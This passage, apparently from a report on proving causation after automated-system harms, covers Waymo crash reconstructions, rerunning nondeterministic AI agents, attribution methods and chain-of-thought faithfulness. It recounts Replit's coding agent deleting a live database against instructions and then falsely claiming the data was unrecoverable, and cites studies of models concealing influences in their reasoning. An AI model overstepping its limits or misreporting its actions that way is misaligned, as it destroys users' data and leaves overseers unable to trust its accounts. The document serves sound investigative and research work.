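The model driver is a demanding standard in some ways. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that no real driver is always attentive, and that a real driver would have to choose which way to swerve. In 16 reconstructed conflicts from Chandler, the model driver prevented 10 collisions and Waymo's software prevented 12.

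The Santa Monica result nevertheless depends on a short interval. If the robotaxi and the model driver both braked as hard as step 3 assumes, the difference between 6 and 14 mph comes from the robotaxi starting to brake about a quarter of a second earlier. An analyst who marked the first sign of the girl slightly sooner could remove much of that difference. Waymo has not published the reconstruction, so outsiders can't check where the analysts put the mark.

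### Would a careful driver have been going 17 mph?

The most important assumption is that the model driver approaches at the same speed as the robotaxi, having done everything else the robotaxi did before the conflict began. Scanlon and colleagues made this assumption to isolate how well a driver responds to an emergency, so their method can't show whether a better driver would have avoided the emergency.

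Koopman objects on these grounds in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, arguing that a child stepping out between vehicles is an ordinary event during school drop-off and that a careful driver would have allowed for it. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that such a driver might have taken another route. NHTSA (2026) is investigating whether the car used appropriate caution, given the time of day and the children nearby.

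Waymo's own figures show how much the approach speed matters. At a constant rate of braking, the distance a car needs is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds:

Slowing from 17 to 6 mph: 17² − 6² = 253  
Stopping from 15 mph: 15² = 225

If the robotaxi had been going 15 mph when the girl appeared at the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching her. An attentive human driver, with the model's braking and a response time between 0.75 and 1.5 seconds, would have needed to be going slightly slower, about 14 mph, to stop in time. A slower car would also have arrived later. The girl was crossing from the car's left and had almost reached its right side, so even a short delay might have let her get across.

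Like the NTSB's braking calculation for San Antonio, this holds the rest of the scene fixed. It also doesn't establish that a careful driver would have been going 14 mph. The robotaxi was already well below the 25 mph limit, though perhaps only because it was still speeding up after its turn. But Waymo's claim that its car did better than an attentive human holds only if that human would also have approached at about 17 mph. The most useful data would be the car's speed in the 15 mph zone and the speeds of human drivers passing the same queue on other school mornings. Mary Cummings, an expert witness in *Benavides*, has asked Waymo to release its video.

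In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, the Reference Driver, which it says can also simulate how a competent driver anticipates danger. The underlying research does not yet cover a case like this one, with a hidden pedestrian. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to two kinds of conflict and tested it on a third, all involving another vehicle. Waymo has released research code for the model, so academics can test it independently, but the non-commercial license may not cover a claimant's paid expert.

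### Why an agent may act differently the second time

Investigators may be able to rerun the AI agent that caused the harm instead of modeling a substitute. But the same agent can act differently when it repeats a task.

**Random sampling.** A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Fixing the random seed makes the picks repeatable if the probabilities stay the same.

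The output can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the software picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to batching. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. A customer's result can therefore depend on how busy the server is. In the lab's test, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical, though processing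 was slower.

The provider may have retired the model since the incident, in which case testing its successor provides little evidence about the original. Websites and databases also change. The retailer could rebuild its server from the nine-day-old backup, but no customers would be connected to the copy, so the database might look unused and the agent might be more likely to delete it, with or without the contractor's note.

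Differences between runs can be large. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyzed 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of software problems. An agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers counted, and it still varied at a temperature of zero. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

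After an incident, investigators need to know how much results vary between runs of the same problem, and an average over hundreds of problems hides most of that variation. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), an agent repeated one office task with the software reset to the same state each time. It earned 19 of 28 points in its best run and none in its worst.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repeatability is a solvable engineering problem. It describes a second method, LLM-42, which checks and redoes calculations only for requests that need to be repeatable, so the amount of extra computation depends on the number of those requests. A provider could use LLM-42 for agents that are able to delete data without slowing down every chatbot. But the method would have to be running before the incident, because a repeatable rerun can't recover the random effects of an earlier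 run. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) warns that results can vary with the hardware, which users often cannot control.

Perfect repeatability would let an investigator reproduce the run that deleted the database. But removing the note changes the input, and a single run without it shows only one of many possible outcomes. A trivial change in wording might produce another, so the investigator would still need many runs to learn how often the agent deletes the database when the note is missing.

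### A worked example

Suppose investigators rebuild the retailer's server and rerun the task 50 times with the note in place and 50 times without it. The agent deletes the database in 30 of the runs with the note and 5 of the runs without it.

Investigators want to know how likely it is that a run that had the note and ended in deletion would have ended differently without the note. Judea Pearl, who helped develop the formal definition of actual cause, called this the probability of necessity. Calculating it means sorting the runs by what would happen with the note and without it.

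| Kind of run | With the note | Without the note | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes either way | Deleted | Deleted | 10% |
| Deletes only with the note | Deleted | Safe | 50% |
| Never deletes | Safe | Safe | 40% |
| Deletes only without the note | Safe | Deleted | 0% (assumed) |

No single run can show which row it belongs to, because it either has the note or doesn't. The shares come from the totals. Without the note, 10% of runs end in deletion, and if the last row is empty, all of these belong in the first. With the note, 60% end in deletion, so the other 50% belong in the second row. The probability of necessity is the second row's share of all the deletions that happen with the note:

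(0.6 − 0.1) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.83

The calculation assumes that removing the note never causes a deletion. This assumption could be false, for example if the note also listed old files that the agent could safely delete instead. Some of the 10% would then belong in the last row, leaving fewer runs in the first row and more in the second. The probability would rise, possibly to 1, so 0.83 is the minimum that these rates allow.

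It also assumes no confounding, meaning that nothing else that affects the outcome differs between the two sets of runs. Investigators can largely ensure this by doing the runs in random order. If they did all the unchanged runs on Monday and all the changed runs on Thursday, a software update on Wednesday could explain any difference in outcomes.

They also have to decide what "without the note" means. They could delete the file, or replace it with an accurate one saying that the database holds live customer records. The accurate note would probably prevent more deletions, but using it would test a different counterfactual, in which the contractor had kept the note up to date.

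### How many reruns are enough?

Fifty runs with the note and fifty without it leave considerable uncertainty. The agent was 6 times as likely to delete the database with the note, but a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 to 14 for that ratio. The probability of necessity equals 1 − 1/ratio, so its interval is about 0.61 to 0.93.

With ten runs of each kind and the same rates (six deletions against one), the interval would be too wide to rule out that the note made no difference. Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point improvement in a coding agent's score on a set of 500 problems takes about 9 runs of each version, and a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

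A single rerun is therefore weak evidence. The agent left the database alone in 20 of the 50 runs where nothing had changed, so if an investigator removed the note, reran the task once and found the database intact, that would not establish that removing the note made the difference. The same problem affects AgenTracer's labels when they rest on one successful rerun.

The interval covers only random variation between runs. If the rebuilt server makes the database look unused when the original server didn't, more runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting for that difference.

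### From a rate to the run that did the harm

The 0.83 is an average over all the runs that ended in deletion, and the run that did the harm may not have been typical. Suppose that in 4 of the 30 deletions, the agent went by the database's name and never opened the note. The note can't have caused those 4, so they are among the 5 or so deletions that, by the earlier calculation, would have happened anyway. That leaves about 1 such deletion among the 26 runs in which the agent read the note, so the probability of necessity for those runs is about 25/26, or 0.96.

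The trace of the original run therefore matters more than the average. The probability is 0 if the trace shows that the agent never opened the note, and close to 1 if it shows that the agent read the note just before ordering the deletion. Investigators can also use the trace to restore the run to the point just before the agent opened the note, then rerun only what came after. This preserves the agent's earlier choices, though the later steps will still vary.

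The probability of necessity is a version of the but-for test, so it also fails when an outcome is overdetermined. If a second file also described the database as an unused copy, investigators would have to remove both files to test the effect of that description.

### What courts make of a doubled risk

US courts have faced a similar problem in lawsuits over drugs and toxic substances. A study may show that a drug makes an illness more common, but it can't identify which patients would have stayed healthy without the drug. Some courts have reasoned that if the drug more than doubles the risk, it more likely than not caused a particular patient's illness. This threshold follows from the same formula, because 1 − 1/ratio exceeds one half when the ratio exceeds 2.

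A federal appeals court applied this rule in *Daubert* in 1995, after the Supreme Court sent the case back. The claimants blamed their birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The court required evidence that Bendectin had more than doubled the risk, and the claimants lost because their experts could not provide it. The Texas Supreme Court took a similar approach to the same drug in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), but held that doubling alone was not enough. Claimants also had to show that they resembled the people in the studies and to rule out other plausible causes with reasonable certainty.

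New Jersey's Supreme Court was more flexible in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), which concerned a man who died of colon cancer after working with asbestos. The plaintiff's expert cited a risk ratio of 1.55, which by the formula gives a probability of 35%. The court refused to make 2 a strict threshold and let the expert combine the studies with evidence about the man himself, such as his lack of other known risk factors.

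New Jersey's approach is sounder, because the formula gives a minimum. Suppose the agent deleted the database in 30 of 50 runs with the note and 20 of 50 without it. The ratio is 1.5, and the formula gives 0.33. But if removing the note sometimes causes deletions, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1. A ratio below 2 therefore means the claimant has not proved causation by this method alone, but it doesn't show that the note probably made no difference.

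Reruns are also better evidence than most studies of drugs or asbestos in one respect, because the investigators decide which runs include the note, whereas people who take a drug may differ in many ways from those who don't. The retailer's ratio of 6 and the bottom of its confidence interval are both well above 2. Under the Texas approach, the vendor's best reply would be that the rebuilt server is not similar enough to the original.

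The vendor could also reply that the retailer tested the wrong change. Reruns without the note show the effect of the note, which the vendor didn't write. To connect the loss to the vendor's design, the retailer would have to rerun the task with the note in place and a confirmation step added. Those reruns could show how often the agent asked for permission and how it described the database when it did, but not how the employee would have answered.

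## Can a model's internals or its own account serve as evidence?

Reruns can show how often the retailer's agent deletes the database when the contractor's note is missing, but not what the model did with the note in the run that caused the loss. An investigator might look for evidence of that in the model's internal calculations or in what the model wrote about its decision.

### The claim that explainable AI can prove causation

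*Black is the new orange* (Padovan, Martins and Reed, 2022) describes a hypothetical crash involving a self-driving car on a two-lane road. An oncoming human driver swerves toward the car to see how it will react, and it moves into the other lane and hits a third party. Tire marks and logs can establish each vehicle's path. The authors would use explainable AI, a set of methods for showing why a model produced an output, to learn why the car moved into that lane and whether it had detected the third party. They conclude that these methods can establish what happened, how and why, and that this is enough for a court to decide factual and legal causation.

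In *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021) make a similar argument about two cars that collide while turning left. They say that if the self-driving car had stored an explanation of each action, investigators could work out which car made the wrong decision and therefore who should pay.

Such explanations would be most useful for "end-to-end" systems, in which one model turns sensor data directly into steering and braking. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) point out in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that errors are easier to trace in a system built from separate modules.

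Both arguments assume the explanation is accurate. A stored explanation can be wrong, as Ford's system was if it classified a driver looking at a phone as "attentive". Padovan and colleagues themselves warn that a company could show an auditor a simplified model that imitates its real system but looks fairer, and that no algorithm can detect this on its own.

Even an accurate explanation leaves much of the legal question open. If the car had detected the third party, a court would still need to know whether braking in its own lane would have prevented the collision, and finding that out requires a simulation. The court would also have to decide whether the manufacturer should have designed the car to brake.

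### Shapley values depend on the comparison

To explain a single output, Padovan and colleagues recommend two methods of feature attribution. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. Shapley values come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide winnings among players who had cooperated, and here the "players" are the features of an input. The Shapley value of feature *i* is:

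φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

*S* is a subset of the *n* features that leaves out feature *i*. v(S) is the model's output when the features in *S* have their actual values and all others have baseline values. The second bracket is therefore the effect of switching feature *i* from its baseline to its actual value. The formula averages this effect over every order in which an analyst could switch the features. With two features there are two orders, and each counts for half.

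Consider the nurse whom the hospital's hiring agent scored 41 out of 100. Suppose the agent would give these scores to applicants who were otherwise like her:

| Experience | No career gap | Two-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 46 | 37 |
| 12 years (hers) | 60 | 41 |
| 20 years | 76 | 47 |

If the baseline is a typical applicant, with 5 years of experience and no gap, the Shapley values are:

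Experience: ½ × (60 − 46) + ½ × (41 − 37) = +9  
Gap: ½ × (37 − 46) + ½ × (41 − 60) = −14

They add up to −5, the difference between her score and the typical applicant's. If the baseline is instead a typical interviewee, with 20 years of experience and no gap, they become:

Experience: ½ × (60 − 76) + ½ × (41 − 47) = −11  
Gap: ½ × (47 − 76) + ½ × (41 − 60) = −24

Her experience now appears to have counted against her. The vendor's expert might prefer to compare her with other applicants who had taken two years off. Her gap would then equal the baseline gap, so its Shapley value would be 0.

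All three calculations are correct, but none gives the figure needed for the but-for test. Without the gap, the nurse would have scored 60, 19 points higher. The Shapley value averages those 19 points with the gap's effect on someone with a different amount of experience.

Choosing a baseline is even harder for an agent's input, because someone has to decide what should replace each passage of a long prompt. Exact calculation also becomes impractical, because even twenty features form about a million sets. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample.

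Researchers have known about other weaknesses for years. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers. Some methods still highlighted nearly the same pixels, although an explanation of what the model had learned should have changed completely. LIME and SHAP (a popular tool for estimating Shapley values) probe a model with artificial cases. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that discriminated by race on real cases but not on these artificial ones, and the resulting explanations often hid the discrimination. In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently flexible models, a family of methods that includes SHAP can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to a change in a feature. Running the model with that change could work better.

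Newer work has not removed these problems. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that different methods can still give substantially different explanations of the same output. They consider attribution useful for debugging and initial audits, but not enough to explain a model's internal computation. They suggest checking attribution scores against the measured effect of changing the part being scored.

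An investigator can use attribution in the same way. A high score for the contractor's words is a good reason to rerun the task without them, but the result is much better evidence than the score. An expert who presented only the score would have to defend the choice of baseline, and might have trouble passing the *Daubert* test.

### Changing a model's activations

Researchers can test a causal claim about a model's computation by changing the activations inside it and observing whether the output changes.

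Suppose the vendor's engineers suspect that a certain group of attention heads carried the note's claim forward to the agent's decision. They run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, in which a note of the same length describes some other database as unused. Just before the model chooses its next command, the probability of deletion is 60% with the original prompt and 10% with the second. The engineers then run the second prompt again, but replace the activations of those heads with the ones saved from the original run. If the probability rises to 50%, the replacement has recovered this share of the difference:

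(0.5 − 0.1) ÷ (0.6 − 0.1) = 80%

The result is causal evidence because the engineers changed only those activations and kept the rest of the input fixed. A probe can only show that the activations contain some information, not that the model used it.

The opposite test can seem to contradict this result. The engineers run the original prompt but replace the same activations with those from the second prompt. If the probability of deletion falls only from 60% to 55%, the deletion depended little on those heads, probably because other parts of the model carried the same information. Barez and colleagues say that many behaviors depend on several redundant pathways. The but-for test can therefore fail inside a model for the same reason it failed for the car with the failed sensor and disabled brakes.

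Explaining one decision in an incident is harder than explaining a general ability. Some recent methods trace the computation for a particular input, but most of them explain only why the model produced one token. The retailer's agent may have written thousands of tokens before it deleted the database, so an analysis of the token that began the deletion command could miss a plan the agent had made much earlier.

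These methods also often fail to give a clear answer. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku and said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Barez and colleagues add that an explanation can be right about one pathway and still miss others.

Analyzing a model's internals can support the claim that a particular computation contributed to an output. It might also help with questions that reruns leave unanswered, such as whether the model took the note's date into account. But outsiders usually can't see or change the activations of a commercial model, so a court might have to rely on the developer's own engineers.

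### Reasoning written before the act

A model's own account is easier to obtain than evidence from its internals. A model writes its chain of thought before it acts, so that text may have influenced the action. An explanation requested afterward could not have influenced it, so the two deserve different weight.

Researchers often test a chain of thought by planting a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. If a model switched to that answer, another model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The table covers the five hints that consisted of added text.

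| Hint | Answers that switched | Reasoning acknowledged the hint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| This answer comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4 |

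Overall, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size was a poor predictor of the rate.

The percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. A second method of classifying the same cases gave 82.6%. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8%, whereas Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had reported 39% in 2025, using less explicit hints. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found an even larger effect in agents, where the measured rate of mismatch between reasoning and action varied about tenfold depending on how the researchers extracted the conclusion from the reasoning.

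Young may also slightly overstate how often models leave out a real influence. He compared a single run without the hint to a single run with it, so some answers might have switched because of random variation between runs. In those cases, the hint would have had no influence to report.

Final answers mention what influenced a model much less often than its reasoning does. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Of the 10,506 such cases in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 55.4% mentioned the hint only in the reasoning and 11.8% did not mention it at all. If a vendor saves an agent's messages to the user but not its chain of thought, an investigator may lose most of the references to what influenced the agent.

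### When the influence arrives through a tool

The hints in those tests were part of the question, whereas the retailer's agent found the note by opening a file. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this difference matters. They asked 15 open-weight models for advice on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt also contained information about the user's preferences, such as a summary of the user's politics or a set of emails that implied them. The same text appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call.

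For answers that matched the user's preference, the researchers then counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. On all 15 models, the reasoning recorded this decision less often when the information came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. It was also less likely to record the decision when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it.

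Instructing the models to name the source of everything they used did not reliably help. Answers sometimes followed the preference with no record of it in the reasoning, and the instruction narrowed the difference in how often this happened between the two routes on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the difference narrowed mainly because unrecorded influence from the user's message became more common.

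Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna read the transcripts and estimate whether each answer had been tailored. It scored 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Access to the reasoning raised its score by at most 0.02 when the information was in the user's message, and made no clear difference when the information came from a tool.

These experiments concerned political and ethical preferences, not facts. An agent may be more likely to mention a note that says a database is unused, since the note is a straightforward reason to delete it. Still, the lack of any mention in the agent's reasoning is only weak evidence that the note played no part, while citing it just before the deletion is fairly good evidence that the agent relied on it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from the 2025 Anthropic study, which found that monitoring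 a chain of thought can flag unwanted behavior but cannot rule it out.

The same review describes evidence that the chain of thought influences the result more when a problem takes a lot of computation. The chain of thought may therefore be a better guide to how an agent calculated a repair schedule than to why it chose one simple command. An investigator can test this influence during a rerun by inserting an error into the reasoning and checking whether the agent acts on it, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) does.

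### The Replit agent's account

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent not to make any more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" after a query came back empty. It also said the data could not be restored because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it restored the data.

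Lemkin could confirm the agent's claim that the database was gone by looking for it. The agent's claim that the data could not be recovered was false, but he found that out only by trying to recover it. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could have restored in minutes, and a court might later have treated a temporary loss as permanent.

Nobody could confirm or refute the agent's claim that it panicked. The claim describes what a person might feel after a disaster, and a model trained on human writing can produce such a sentence whatever caused the deletion. It also distracts from the design problem that let the agent delete live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible, and the company began separating development databases from live ones.

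Lindsey and colleagues compared a model's explanation with the computation behind it. They found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimated the total and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is the method schools teach.

Explanations of mistakes can also sound thoughtful without being informative. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged which text a 17-year-old had written. The researchers then revealed the correct answer and asked for an explanation. The models blamed the text or the setup only four times in 603 sessions. One model began by thanking the user in 108 of its 114 sessions. The bias in the models' judgments was strongest in the model that described it most fluently.

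*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that an agent's answer about whether it would have deleted the database without the note would be of little use to an investigator. Across nine tests, models predicted how often they would do things such as lie under pressure or misuse a tool. A model's answers about itself predicted its behavior no better than its answers about capable AI agents in general, and no better than other models' answers about themselves. The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was that it understated harmful behavior.

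### Checking an account against the records

Human witnesses also misremember, rationalize and lie, and courts still hear them. Even a false account can give an investigator something to check. Padovan and colleagues compare an AI system's logs to a witness's recollection, and some of their methods to an interview.

Some evidence supports using a model's own account. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behavior. These explanations helped more than those written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was more capable. This is hard to reconcile fully with *Strangers to Themselves*, but the two papers tested different tasks. Explaining an answer it has just given may be easier for a model than estimating how often it would misbehave.

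Training may also improve such accounts. According to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models trained to explain their own internal computations did so better than other models could, but models do not always have this ability without training. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that findings on whether explanations reflect the process behind an answer are mixed to negative.

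The reply is therefore right about claims that investigators can check. The table gives examples that the retailer's agent might produce.

| Claim in the agent's account | How to check it |
|---|---|
| It read the contractor's note before deleting the database | The scaffolding's log of files opened, compared with an outside record |
| It asked for permission and received it | An approval record that the agent could not write to |
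| It would not have deleted the database without the note | Repeated reruns without the note |
| The data cannot be recovered | An attempt to recover a copy of the storage |
| It believed that deletion was safe | Reasoning written before the deletion, and perhaps internal analysis |
| It panicked | No established method |

Investigators should ask for the model's account early and record the exact wording of their questions, because a question such as "Why did you trust the old note?" suggests an answer. They can also ask in several new sessions, which is impossible with a human witness. But agreement among the answers isn't independent confirmation, because each comes from the same model reading the same trace. In a new session, the model has no information about the original run beyond that trace.

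*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a more direct test that examines whether a model's decision and its report about that decision use the same internal computation. If they do, the report is more likely to depend on what produced the decision and less likely to be a plausible guess. To help a court assess an agent's claim that it panicked, the test would first have to work on the model that was running at the time of the incident, and on runs far longer than a single question and answer.
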